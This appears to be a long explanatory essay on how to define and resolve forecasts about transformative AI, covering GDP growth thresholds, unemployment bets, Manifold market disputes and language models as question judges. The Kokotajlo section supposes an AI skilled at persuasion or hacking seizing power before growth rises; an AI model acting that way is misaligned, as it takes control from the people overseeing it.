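Economic growth fits the historical comparison in the 2016 definition of transformative AI. *Economic Impacts of Artificial General Intelligence* estimates from a chart of the past 2,000 years that successive doublings of world output took about 1,500, 320, 80, 40 and 20 years. Annual growth was about a quarter of a percent around 1500 and passed 1% in the 1800s. A rise from 3% to 30% a year would be at least as large an acceleration, but would happen much faster. But growth during the industrial revolution never came near 15% a year, so a threshold at that level is stricter than the phrase "comparable to the industrial revolution" suggests.

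Economic theory also gives a reason to expect fast growth from AI that can replace workers. Today a company that buys more machines eventually runs short of people to use them. If the machines could do all the work, including making more machines, that limit would disappear. Suppose a stock of such machines produces net output worth 40% of its value each year, and the owners reinvest three-quarters of that output. Both the stock and its output then grow by 30% a year. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) argues that with full automation, growth could approach the rate at which computing power accumulates, which has historically been 20–30% a year.

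Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100. They caution against placing much confidence in this estimate because it extends economic models far beyond the conditions in which they have been tested.

A growth threshold is also hard to meet through a narrow success, such as training a model to pass one exam. If world output really does rise by 30%, something enormous has happened. But the threshold would miss an enormous change that came without that growth.

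### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, made the best-known argument of this kind in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He starts from the premise that people who want to prevent an AI disaster need to forecast when it will be too late. He calls this the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. It could come well before the disaster, for example when a company deploys a dangerous system.

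Kokotajlo's argument applies to people who use GDP growth as a proxy for when AI will become powerful or dangerous. Others need to forecast growth for its own sake, such as a finance ministry planning pensions.

His next premise is that faster growth would result from AI's abilities and so come after them. Businesses first have to buy the systems, reorganise their work and build new factories. Data centre construction counts towards GDP, so AI can raise growth before it can do much, but this effect is small compared with the thresholds. The largest cloud companies plan more than $690 billion of capital spending in 2026, about 2% of American GDP, and part of it pays for imported equipment or buildings abroad.

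The point of no return would also result from AI's abilities, but perhaps from different ones and after a different delay. An AI that was very good at persuasion or hacking might seize power, or help a small group seize it, without being able to run a farm or a hospital. Suppose AI that could transform the economy arrives in 2029 and takes five years to spread, while AI that could take control arrives in 2031 and needs one year to do so. The point of no return would then come in 2032, two years before the growth figures change.

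Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that this order is unlikely, because companies will probably have made a great deal of money selling slightly weaker AI before anyone builds one capable of taking over. His argument is strong if AI improves gradually and customers adopt it quickly. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI companies' revenue has grown about as fast as his view would suggest, but AI has also solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics while no large economy has come close to 15% growth.

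Kokotajlo accepts that growth could come years before the point of no return. He concludes only that the two are loosely connected, which follows if either could plausibly come first.

He applies the same reasoning to "takeoff speed", or how quickly AI goes from useful to overwhelmingly powerful. Christiano had proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. In late October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 43% chance of a four-year doubling before 2050. But AI's abilities could leap ahead in months while building permits and a shortage of power stations held back output, in which case growth figures would be a poor measure of how fast AI itself had changed.

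AI could cause a catastrophe without first accelerating economic growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's expectation that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". If he is right, every question about whether growth will accelerate will appear on track to resolve No until the catastrophe, after which no one will be alive to resolve it.

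### What GDP leaves out

GDP, like company revenue, measures what people pay for a service, not what it is worth to them. A family that replaces a paid tutor with a free AI can spend the money it saves on something else, but GDP doesn't include the free lessons. Statisticians adjust price indexes for better quality and new products, but this is difficult, especially for a product with no price.

This problem is probably too small to explain why GDP hasn't jumped already. Stanford HAI estimates that Americans get $172 billion a year in consumer surplus from generative AI, a little over half a percent of American GDP. Adding all of it to GDP in a single year would still leave growth far below 15%. The problem could matter much more if AI came to provide free medical advice, legal help and teaching to everybody.

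Bottlenecks are a more serious difficulty. Suppose every product needs one hour of design and one hour of assembly, and neither can replace the other. With 100 hours of labour, the economy makes 50 products. If AI then provides unlimited design without labour, all 100 hours can go into assembly, and the economy makes 100 products. Better or faster design can't raise output further, because assembly now limits it.

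AI has taken over half of all work in this economy, and everyone could be twice as rich. But if the change takes ten years at a steady rate, growth is only about 7% a year, since 1.072 multiplied by itself ten times is 2. That meets none of the 15%, 20% and 30% thresholds, even with another 3% a year of ordinary growth. The same calculation for other shares of work gives:

| Share of work that becomes free | Output rises to | Annual growth over ten years |
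|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 7.2% |
| 75% | 4 times | 14.9% |
| 90% | 10 times | 25.9% |
| 95% | 20 times | 34.9% |

AI would have to take over about 93% of the work to sustain 30% growth for ten years. Speed matters just as much. If the first doubling of output took two years instead of ten, growth would be 41% a year, above every threshold.

Strict complementarity is an extreme assumption, since people can often find a way around a shortage. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes a more general case, in which machines and labour can replace each other to some degree. If they are close enough substitutes, accumulating machines may be enough to sustain long-run growth. Otherwise, growth also requires technology that makes workers more productive. AI could make machines better substitutes for labour by learning the remaining tasks, or it could invent better tools for the people who still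 do them. A forecast of 30% growth therefore depends largely on how much of the work the forecaster expects AI to remain unable to do.

### Growth with many causes

The 2016 definition requires AI to "precipitate" a transition, which suggests a single trigger, but past transitions seldom had one. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* cites Robert Ayres's account of five technological transformations since 1770, each of which came from a cluster of innovations. The steam engine had such a large effect partly because Britain also had coal, canals, overseas markets and investors.

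Growth statistics also can't show whether software has already precipitated a transition comparable to the industrial revolution. The world economy has grown far more since 1940 than it did in the classic decades of the industrial revolution, and it couldn't run today without software. But oil, antibiotics, container ships and the spread of schooling might deserve the credit instead.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines for Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI more exactly, as software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast. To exclude delays in adoption, the definition assumes that people use the software wherever it would be profitable. This answers part of Kokotajlo's objection but makes the question almost impossible to resolve, because no statistical agency can report how fast the economy would have grown if everybody had adopted AI.

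### When experts expect capable AI and ordinary growth

Low growth forecasts can come from doubts about AI itself or about the effect it would have on the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. The study, by the Forecasting Research Institute and economists at several universities and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public.

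Respondents first gave forecasts for the American economy in 2030 and 2050. They then gave new forecasts for each of three scenarios for AI in 2030, much like those the institute wrote in 2025:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, robots wash dishes as quickly as people, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
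- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, completes years of research in months or days, and outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents.

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, and respondents were told that laws or habits might delay its use. On average, the economists put the chance of either the moderate or the rapid scenario at 61.4%. Yet the median respondent in every group expected annual growth of only 2.5%, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

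Even in the rapid scenario, the experts expected growth of only about 4% a year, and the economists expected 3.5%. They thought the share of adults who work or look for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. The economists expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth by 2050. Karger and colleagues note that each of these changes has a historical parallel, such as the growth rates after the Second World War.

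These experts can imagine AI that beats people at most tasks and still expect growth far below any of the thresholds. Many Metaculus forecasters evidently disagree, since they gave a 58% chance of 30% growth within 15 years of human-level AI. The study also found that the experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, not of how fast AI would progress. A breakthrough in AI would therefore not resolve most of their disagreement.

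The medians don't show how likely respondents thought an extreme outcome was. Someone can expect 2.5% growth and still give a 10% chance of 15%. The economists' ranges were much wider in the rapid scenario, which suggests they were far from certain. Respondents also answered before AI's mathematical results in the autumn of 2026, though those results are more relevant to whether the rapid scenario will happen than to what would follow from it.

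### Unemployment

Unemployment looks like a more direct measure of harm to workers than economic growth, and agencies publish it every month. In May 2025, the superforecaster David Manheim bet that the American unemployment rate would average more than 8% in 2027. Under the terms in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (Grilo, 2025), Vasco Grilo donates $2,000 to a cause of Manheim's choice if the rate is above 8%, and otherwise Manheim donates $1,000 to a cause of Grilo's choice. Manheim therefore breaks even if the chance of a rate above 8% is about one in three.

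The US unemployment rate averaged more than 8% each year from 2009 to 2012, after a financial crisis, and again in 2020, during a pandemic, so Manheim could easily win for reasons unrelated to AI.

The unemployment rate can also miss workers whom AI replaces, because it counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for a job. If 620 of 1,000 adults are in the labour force and 25 of those are unemployed, the rate is 4%. If AI then eliminates 70 jobs and all 70 people look for new ones, the rate rises to 15.3%. If they all retire or give up looking instead, it rises only to 4.5%, while the labour force shrinks from 62% of adults to 55%, the same fall that Karger and colleagues' experts expected in the rapid scenario.

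Short deadlines are also a problem because a question can resolve No even if the longer-term prediction behind it is right. In a June 2026 discussion on Astral Codex Ten, readers tried to turn a prediction that AI would replace half of all jobs over ten years into a bet that could be settled soon. One suggestion was a 5% fall in knowledge-work employment by the end of 2027, since half in ten years is 5% a year. But new technology usually spreads slowly at first and then faster, and the readers thought a 10% fall by 2030 was more reasonable.

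### Seventeen ways to lose a bet

In February 2026 the essayist Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, a $5,000 bet that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the economy within three years. He chose economic statistics because he considers them more or less objective, whereas people can keep changing what they mean by "AGI" or "the Singularity", as Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes him. DeBoer would win only if every one of 17 conditions held on 14 February 2029. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists them:

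| American statistic | DeBoer's condition |
|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | At most 18% |
| Labour force participation, ages 25–54 | At least 68% |
| Jobs in any one occupational category | No category loses 50% or more |
| Real GDP, compared with February 2026 | Between −30% and +35% |
| Labour productivity growth outside farming | At most 8% in any year and 20% over three years |
| S&P 500 share index, compared with February 2026 | Between −60% and +225% |
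| Consumer price inflation, three-year average | Between −2% and +18% a year |
| Median profit margin of the Fortune 500 companies | Between 2% and 35% |
| Five largest companies' share of the S&P 500's value | At most 65% |
| Professional and business services jobs | Fall by at most 35% |
| Combined jobs of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers | Fall by at most 45% |
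| Median real wage in computer and mathematical occupations | Falls by at most 60% |
| Graduates' earnings advantage over people with only a high school education | At least 30% |
| Gini coefficient (inequality, from 0 to 1) | Below 0.60 |
| Top 1%'s share of income | Below 35% |
| Top 0.1%'s share of wealth | Below 30% |
| Median household income relative to the mean | Falls by at most 40% |

Most of the limits are very wide. Unemployment could reach 17% and a third of professional jobs could disappear, and the economy would still count as "normal". In a comment on Kling's article, deBoer defended the 18% limit by pointing out that unemployment had reached about 15% only a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI. He had found it hard to set limits that another kind of catastrophe wouldn't cross, so he made them wide to protect himself. As a result, AI could also cause great disruption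 without crossing them.

The limit on productivity is probably the strictest of the broad economic limits. GDP could grow by 10% a year for three years and stay within its 35% limit. But unless people worked many more hours, productivity would grow by more than 8% a year, and deBoer would lose.

The condition about occupational categories is even stricter if it applies to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' more than 800 detailed occupations rather than its 22 major groups. If each detailed occupation independently had a 0.1% chance of halving within three years, perhaps because the agency reclassified some of its jobs, the chance that at least one would halve would be 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or about 55%. Kling thought deBoer had been rash to include this condition, and a Manifold trader suggested interpreters and translators as an occupation that AI might halve. On Manifold's *Will the US economy still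 be normal*, which has a separate price for each condition, traders considered this one the most likely to fail.

On 23 February 2026, Manifold traders gave deBoer a 61% chance of meeting all 17 conditions, close to Kling's 60%. The remaining 39% or 40% is not a forecast of economic upheaval, because deBoer loses if even one condition fails. If each condition had a 97% chance of holding and they were independent, all 17 would hold only 60% of the time. They aren't independent, but a long list still gives deBoer many ways to lose for minor reasons. Kling expected many or all of the limits to be broken in six or eight years, so he could think deBoer was wrong about AI and still expect him to win the bet.

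Alexander declined the three-year version of the bet. Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026) quotes his reply that his median date for AGI was in the early 2030s, and that AGI might take a few more years to affect the economy so deeply. He offered to make the same bet for 2036.

If the bet ran for ten years with the same limits, GDP would break the upper limit with growth of just over 3% a year, which would be good but hardly revolutionary. The limit for the S&P 500 would be even less suitable, because the index rose by more than 225% in the ten years before deBoer made his offer. The two men would have to recalculate most of the limits to keep the bet about AI.

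### Was it AI?

Three years earlier, in Astral Codex Ten's *Grading my 2018 predictions for 2023* (2023), Alexander had given a 15% chance that by 1 January 2028 some big indicator such as GDP, unemployment or inflation would show "a visible bump or dip as a direct effect of AI". He excluded indirect effects, such as deaths from an AI-designed pandemic. His reasoning was a version of the economist Robert Solow's remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Alexander thought AI could become a $100 billion field and revolutionise a few industries without changing the trend of the whole economy by 2028.

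This forecast specifies the cause, which deBoer's conditions leave out. But a reader on Astral Codex Ten asked how anyone would know whether AI had caused a change in these indicators, and the forecast includes no method for telling. For example, the economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for about 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. He added that without the boom in data centres, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more. A resolver would have to decide whether spending on AI counts as a direct effect of AI, and then estimate how much of it replaced other growth.

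Better data doesn't always show whether AI caused a fall in employment. Karger and colleagues describe an American study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall among young workers, but it wasn't strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. Since economists with detailed records of individual firms can't agree on the cause, a resolver with only the national unemployment rate is unlikely to be able to identify it.

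Manifold's market on a developed country allows for such disputes. A note advises whoever resolves it to wait for analysis from bodies such as the OECD, and to leave the market open if the cause is disputed. The note also says that nothing except AI could plausibly raise GDP so much, but Ireland's experience contradicts this. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* leaves AI out of its criteria. That makes the bet easy to settle, but MacAskill's side would also win if a war economy like that of 1942 produced the growth.

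### Figures that change after publication

Statistical agencies revise their estimates as more data arrives, sometimes for years. The terms of the August 2026 bet cover revisions in unusual detail. It settles as soon as any official release shows a quarter that meets the threshold. But if the figure is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the agency's third estimate for that quarter, and later revisions can't reopen the bet. If the agency stops publishing the series, a neutral arbiter decides.

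Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* is looser and resolves Yes if the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund, the United Nations or another credible institution reports such growth. These organisations can weight countries differently when they add up world output, so one might report 31% growth and another 28%. The market's creator may exclude a source he considers unreliable, which leaves the decision to him in a close case.

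The criteria also don't require both years' figures to come from the same release. In 2014 Nigeria updated the way it calculated GDP, and its estimate for the previous year rose by 89%. Anyone who compared the new figure with one from an older release would have found apparent explosive growth caused by the change in method.

DeBoer's bet has a simpler timing problem. The United States publishes official GDP by quarter, so there is no official figure for February 2026 to compare with. The Census Bureau usually publishes a year's household income figures the following September, so the latest figures available on 14 February 2029 would cover 2027. A collapse in 2028 would not count unless the two sides agreed to wait for that year's figures.

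## Who settles the question, and what forecasters are rewarded for

Freddie deBoer used 17 conditions to define a normal economy for his bet, and he could still have lost it over one odd occupation. A question writer can avoid such lists by keeping the vague word and naming someone to decide whether it applies. "Will we have AGI by 2030?" then becomes "Will this person say in 2030 that we have AGI?" Forecasters need to know what the judge will accept, what they stand to gain, and whether they will still be available to decide.

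### A series of markets that lost its judge

In 2023 a Manifold user called RemNi began a series of markets on whether AGI would arrive before 2024, 2025 and so on, up to 2048. The markets share a three-sentence definition, which Manifold displays on *Will we get AGI before 2026?* Under this definition, AGI can apply its intelligence to a wide variety of problems, much as a human does. Unlike narrow AI, it can in theory perform any intellectual task that a person can. It can also reason, plan, think abstractly, "learn quickly, and learn from experience".

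RemNi, who created Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, knew that its definition was thin. In an early comment, RemNi said that no published list of criteria seemed right yet and promised to write one if none turned up. RemNi later deleted the account, and the definition stayed as it was.

By April 2025, 316 people had traded on the 2026 market, and nobody had the authority to answer their questions. Daniel Reeves, who is a Manifold moderator as well as a newsletter writer, asked them what should replace the missing judge. They considered four options:

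| Option | Argument for it | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Copy Manifold's market on a long, adversarial Turing test | Many people already follow it, because Manifold's AI page uses it for a countdown clock | Holders of Yes, if an AI can pass the test before it meets RemNi's definition |
| Use the drop-in remote worker | Several traders thought it closer to what people mean by AGI | Holders of No, since Reeves expected it to be harder to satisfy than the Turing test |
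| Keep RemNi's text and enforce all of it | Some traders had bet on the words about learning | Holders of No, since this is arguably the strictest standard |
| Annul the markets | Nobody would lose under rules they had not agreed to | Anyone whose shares had fallen in value |

Annulling a market favors traders who were losing over those who were winning. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?* stood at 52% in April 2025 and 29% in April 2026. Someone who bought Yes at 52% had lost 44% of their stake a year later, but would get it all back if the market were annulled. Someone who had correctly bet on the fall would have to give up their profit. One trader argued that taking back profits years later makes the whole site worse.

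Reeves disclosed that he was betting heavily on No. He wrote on Manifold that his "ironic bias" was to choose the Turing test, the option that would hurt him, so that nobody could accuse him of bias. But he thought most traders would dislike that choice, because many had bet No on the understanding that RemNi would never accept a Turing test as proof.

The traders also disagreed about what the original words required. One pointed out that taking notes, as Claude did while playing *Pokémon*, might count as learning from experience, or the AI might need to keep retraining itself to qualify. Another replied that no deployed model learned in a way remotely like human memory. During the argument, traders bet 4,000 and 1,250 mana on No, and each bet pushed the price down to 5%.

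A trader called Primer, who said he had no stake, wanted moderators without positions to make the decision. He noticed that people were already trading the market against other markets whose criteria it might adopt. Those traders were betting on which definition would be chosen, not on progress in AI.

The argument ended on 2 November 2025, when a moderator called Stralor tied the series to Reeves's own AGI market. If that market resolves No, the series automatically does too. If it resolves Yes, the moderators will "dig into the nitty gritty" before deciding, so a Yes in the series also needs their agreement. This rule favored holders of No, including Reeves, although another moderator wrote it.

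The 2026 market had fallen to 1.1% by the day before the decision and almost certainly resolved to No. AGI in 2025 would also have resolved the 2027 market to Yes, but that market was still open at 3% in May 2026.

Prices had fallen throughout the series. On Manifold, the 2027 market had stood at 19% in April 2025, and the 2028 market fell from 34% that month to 14% on 4 November. Prices fell partly because less time remained. When a trader asked about the drop in the 2027 market, one answer was that excitement had faded after OpenAI announced its o3 model. Another was that traders had realised that the creator was gone and that moderators would be "predictably more conservative". That realisation would lower the price even if traders had not changed their views on when AGI will arrive.

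### Going by "vibes"

Some question creators say they will follow their own impressions. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher in AI security, published a set of questions about the future of AI, which somebody copied to Manifold. One of them, *Will people regularly trust AI systems to "know best"*, is about whether people will believe an AI's answer even when it seems unreasonable. Its creator will decide the answer "mostly on 'vibes'". The question will resolve Yes if people treat AI as a nearly infallible oracle, and No if they are generally suspicious of it. One test is whether they would believe an AI over Wikipedia.

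Another question, Manifold's *Impact of AI has significantly, and discontinuously, increased the concentration of power or wealth*, shows why someone might want such a judge. The judge will look at pay gaps, the distribution of power and media coverage of the subject. The answer would be Yes if the state of the world made the judge think "wow, this is very different and very bad", but not if billionaires were only slightly richer and there was only slightly more surveillance. It would be Yes, for example, if everyone became richer while a few people gained total control through mass surveillance, a change that an index of inequality could fail to reflect at all.

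The drawback is that forecasters can't tell what would be enough for a Yes. A trader asked what percentage of people had to trust AI, and the criteria give no figure. They also don't make clear whose impressions count, which matters because two people could watch the same colleagues consult a chatbot and form different impressions. Carlini wrote the text used on Manifold, including the word "I", but the person who opens a Manifold market normally settles it.

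Some markets have even less specific criteria. When a trader on Manifold asked for the resolution criteria of a market on whether discussion of AGI would give way to more immediate topics, the only answer was "his personal judgment."

### Creators who bet in their own markets

Reeves defended letting creators bet in markets they judge, even though this gives them an obvious reason to cheat. He was commenting on his own AGI market on Manifold, where he was trading. He said that he creates markets mostly so that he can bet in them, so a ban would mean fewer markets. He wouldn't mind Scott Alexander betting in a market that Alexander was judging, because he thinks Alexander would worry so much about the conflict of interest that he would lean against his own side. Reeves also thinks that keeping creators neutral "hardly scratches the surface" of the problem, because definitions are so difficult.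 He would rather trust a creator who trades, discloses it and explains every decision than one who has no stake but writes vague criteria.

He promised to hear objections and to let someone else make the final decision "if needed", but admitted that traders would have to trust him to judge when that was. He also liked another user's idea of putting a red warning sign on markets where the creator holds a position.

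Several traders were unconvinced. One sold his shares because he didn't think people should bet where a judgement call was likely. Primer suggested a provisional market in which people could work out the criteria. Reeves would then annul that market and replace it with a final version, perhaps run by someone else. Reeves thought it was enough to tell people not to trade yet, but they traded anyway.

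Primer also asked why the market wasn't simply about when Reeves himself would consider AGI to have arrived. Reeves replied that it couldn't rest on his judgement alone, because then he couldn't bet. That answer weakens his defence, because a question about his opinion would at least have been clear, and he avoided it partly because he wanted to bet.

Reeves is probably right that an honest, open creator with a stake is better than a careless one without a stake, but traders often can't tell which kind they have. *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted* describes a 2023 market on whether a statement on AI risk would appear. The creator and another user kept buying Yes. This was the creator's first market, and some traders feared he would buy many Yes shares and then resolve it to Yes whatever happened. Manifold's staff promised to correct a false resolution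 so that people could trade on what they believed about the event. The statement did appear, and in it AI researchers and company leaders called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Before that, a cautious trader had to estimate both the chance of the statement and the chance of fraud.

A deadline for changing a question's rules limits what its creator can do later. The creator of Manifold's *AI for AI 1*, a question about when AI will match an intern at machine learning engineering, allowed himself one month to amend the criteria. After that, traders knew the final wording, though he would still interpret it.

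### A standing panel

A panel can continue after any one member leaves, and it can cancel out individual mistakes. If five judges each reach the right verdict 80% of the time, independently of one another, a majority of them will be right about 94% of the time. But if they all trained in the same field and tend to make the same mistakes, the majority may be right no more often than a single judge.

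In December 2023, Nuño Sempere, Misha Yagudin, David Mathers and a fourth researcher produced *AI safety forecasting questions*, a long list commissioned by Open Philanthropy. Many of the questions depend on a "resolution council", a group that would make a subjective judgement where no published source could settle them. One asks for the council's best estimate of the share of GDP that will go to salaries in various years up to 2100, and another for its estimate of how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. China is unlikely to publish that number, so the council would have to make a good-faith guess.

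A council can also keep a question from being decided for a trivial reason. If no lab has run an AI on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a panel of experts can still judge whether a current model could explore 24 rooms of it with a suitable set-up. Forecasters would then consider AI's abilities rather than whether anyone would hold a demonstration, but they would also have to predict what the experts will consider obvious.

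The list acknowledges a limit to this method. One question is how much risk of extinction or permanent takeover comes from the first training run at least 10 times the size of GPT-4's. A council could supply a number, but it "wouldn't necessarily have more information than other forecasters". If the run goes well, the council still won't know whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in five, so its verdict would be another forecast, made later.

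Panels also take work. The list defines automation by how many fewer human hours would be needed to produce what people produced in 2023. Resolving a question on this basis might, according to the list, require a small research project. That research would need funding, and a panel for a question about 2100 would also need to replace members who die. Metaculus later developed a subset of the questions for its own series.

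### When the price decides

A market can also do without a judge and resolve according to its own price. Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?* comes close to this. It is based on a 2023 essay by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, which sorts the possible futures into five. In May 2025 the prices were:

| Future | Meaning | Price |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | AI has no huge impact | 6% |
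| Futurama | Great advances, and civilisation recognisably continues | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | Great harm, and civilisation recognisably continues | 9% |
| Singularia | AI systems act as "benevolent gods" | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | AI causes human extinction or something similar | 30% |

The market runs until 2150, and its creator admits it is as much an opinion poll as a prediction market. He plans to use the prices as a Schelling point, an answer people settle on because each expects the others to choose it. He may depart from the prices if he thinks they are wrong or manipulated.

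A trader wondered whether a future in which AI increased inequality would count as AI-Dystopia. Another noted that such a future might be hard to distinguish from AI-Fizzle if the AI stayed in the background and people blamed automation in general. A third joked that a real dystopia would force the market to resolve as Singularia. The same problem applies to any human judge, because some of the possible outcomes would limit what the judge was free to say.

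If a market pays out its final price, a share bought at 36 cents returns a profit only if the price later rises. A trader who is certain that Futurama describes the future therefore has no reason to buy if they expect the price to stay there, while a trader who thinks Futurama is nonsense should buy if they expect it to become fashionable. The economist John Maynard Keynes compared this kind of investing to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest.

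Manifold's *Will the % chance of this question be positive or negative* resolves Yes if its own price is above 50% at the start of 2026. Under its criteria, the real effects of technology don't matter. If everyone expects Yes, they will buy Yes and make it come true, and the same goes for No. The criteria also contradict each other, since a price of exactly 50% leads to No under one rule and to a partial resolution under another.

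Such markets can still settle near the truth when it is obvious, because traders expect one another to converge on it. Reeves once ran a market on whether Joe Biden would still be president at the end of October 2022, to be settled at the price where trading stabilized. Accrue's *Manifold Creator* lists it as resolved at 81%. Biden was still president, so the market was 19 points short even though anyone could have looked up the answer. Traders have no comparable fact to converge on for the five futures.

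Polymarket's token holders face a similar incentive when they vote on disputes, because those on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners. In most cases the easiest answer to agree on is the correct one. But Astral Codex Ten describes how this failed in a vote on whether Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal with the United States. Holders of Yes pushed for a resolution while Polymarket's staff were away. With two minutes left, an employee recommended No. Voters would normally have followed that recommendation, but it was too late for them to switch. Polymarket then changed its recommendation to match the vote, and 99% of the final vote was for Yes.

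### Language models as judges

Zvi Mowshowitz set up markets on ten predictions for 2026 from the *State of AI Report*, a yearly review of the field. In *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, he says he will resolve the markets according to the predictors' own assessment. If they don't publish one, he will give the exact wording of the predictions to one of Anthropic's models.

The State of AI Report grades its own predictions rather kindly. It predicted that Donald Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. Trump did issue an order against state AI laws. The report found no matching Supreme Court decision but still marked the prediction "Partial". On a strict reading the answer is No, and a yes/no market has no simple way to use "Partial". A language model that saw only the wording might well have graded the prediction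 more strictly.

The best measurements of how well models settle forecasting questions come from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a system, built at the forecasting company FutureSearch, that both writes and settles questions. AI agents read news articles and company forecasts, searched the web and drafted 14,073 questions. Other agents rejected those that looked ambiguous, dull or hard to resolve. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 questions remained, on subjects such as court cases, hurricanes and the war in Gaza. All were due to resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025.

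Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro then looked up each answer. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave a further opinion on those. To check the results, an expert forecaster resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, spending an average of 13 minutes on each, and found four errors. Two were wrong Yes or No answers, one in each direction, and the other two were answers to questions that the system should have annulled.

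From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%. The figure is slightly above 4% because they start by assuming that every error rate is equally likely, which is equivalent to adding one error and one success to the sample, giving 5/102. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 9.8%. Using the same method, they estimate that 3.9% of the questions needed annulment, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. However, Metaculus questions often run for years, which gives sources more time to disappear.

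An error rate of 5% would be good for routine questions, and Manifold's human creators may well do worse. But it is weak evidence of how a model would judge whether AI had transformed society, because the system had kept only about one question in nine, and each had to get the top rating for clarity and for being easy to resolve automatically. Nearly every question in the earlier sections would have failed that filter.

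Three of the 100 questions deserved annulment, and the system caught one. Across all 1,499 questions, the Gemini agents alone would have annulled none, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. Agents that always find an answer are poorly suited to judging vague questions, which often have no correct answer. Adding more copies of the same model would help only a little. The two agents with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third agent, which had different instructions, on 100 to 102.

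Good Judgment's *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions* is more sceptical about AI's ability to write forecasting questions. The company, which sells forecasts made by people, asked four leading chatbots for questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. ChatGPT kept proposing questions about United Nations action, whose answers would have been close to certain in advance because Russia has a veto in the Security Council. Bosse and colleagues' system avoids some of this by discarding most of its drafts, but outside experts still considered 12 of 149 questions ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

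In 2026 some Manifold markets went further and let an AI run the whole market. In Manifold's *AI singularity props*, an AI adds new options, rewrites unclear criteria and decides the results. Traders can type a command to submit evidence and request a resolution, which is convenient but lets people with money at stake choose what the AI reads. If a question is about whether Anthropic or OpenAI has built AGI, a model from either company is also an awkward choice of judge.

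### Paid to predict the judge

Forecasters earn points or money for predicting the judge's decision, whoever the judge is. The calculation is the same as for a checklist of abilities. Suppose a trader thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The trader also thinks Manifold's moderators have a 60% chance of recognising AGI if it arrives, and no chance of declaring that it has arrived if it hasn't. The trader should pay 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 cents, for a Yes share. Another trader who trusts the moderators completely but gives AGI a 30% chance should pay the same. The market stood at 29% in April 2026, and nobody can tell from the price which of these views it reflects.

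This needn't be a serious fault if the judge is competent and forecasters know the judge's standards, because a trader then has to think about AI to predict the verdict. It becomes a serious fault when the easiest way to improve a forecast is to study the judge, for example by reading RemNi's old comments or working out which moderators hold No shares.

### Winnings that nobody can spend

Nobody would be left to collect a reward for correctly predicting the end of the world, and even a perfect judge can't fix that. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have killed everyone by 2040, and the market price is 10%. Yes shares look underpriced, but the trader can't profit from holding them until the question resolves.

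No shares are a better deal even for this pessimist. A hundred of them cost 90 mana. The trader gains 10 mana if humanity survives, which the trader considers 70% likely, and won't be alive to bear the loss if it doesn't. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 90% would have the same reason to buy No.

The problem is milder when people survive but money matters less. Let p be the trader's probability of Yes, q the price, and w the value of a unit of money in the Yes world compared with the No world. Buying a Yes share gains (1 − q) × w with probability p and loses q with probability 1 − p. The trader breaks even when

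q = pw / (pw + 1 − p).

For someone who believes that the chance of AGI is 50%, this gives:

| Value of money if AGI arrives (w) | Highest price worth paying for Yes |
|---|---|
| Nothing (0) | 0% |
| A tenth as much (0.1) | 9% |
| The same (1) | 50% |
| Three times as much (3) | 75% |

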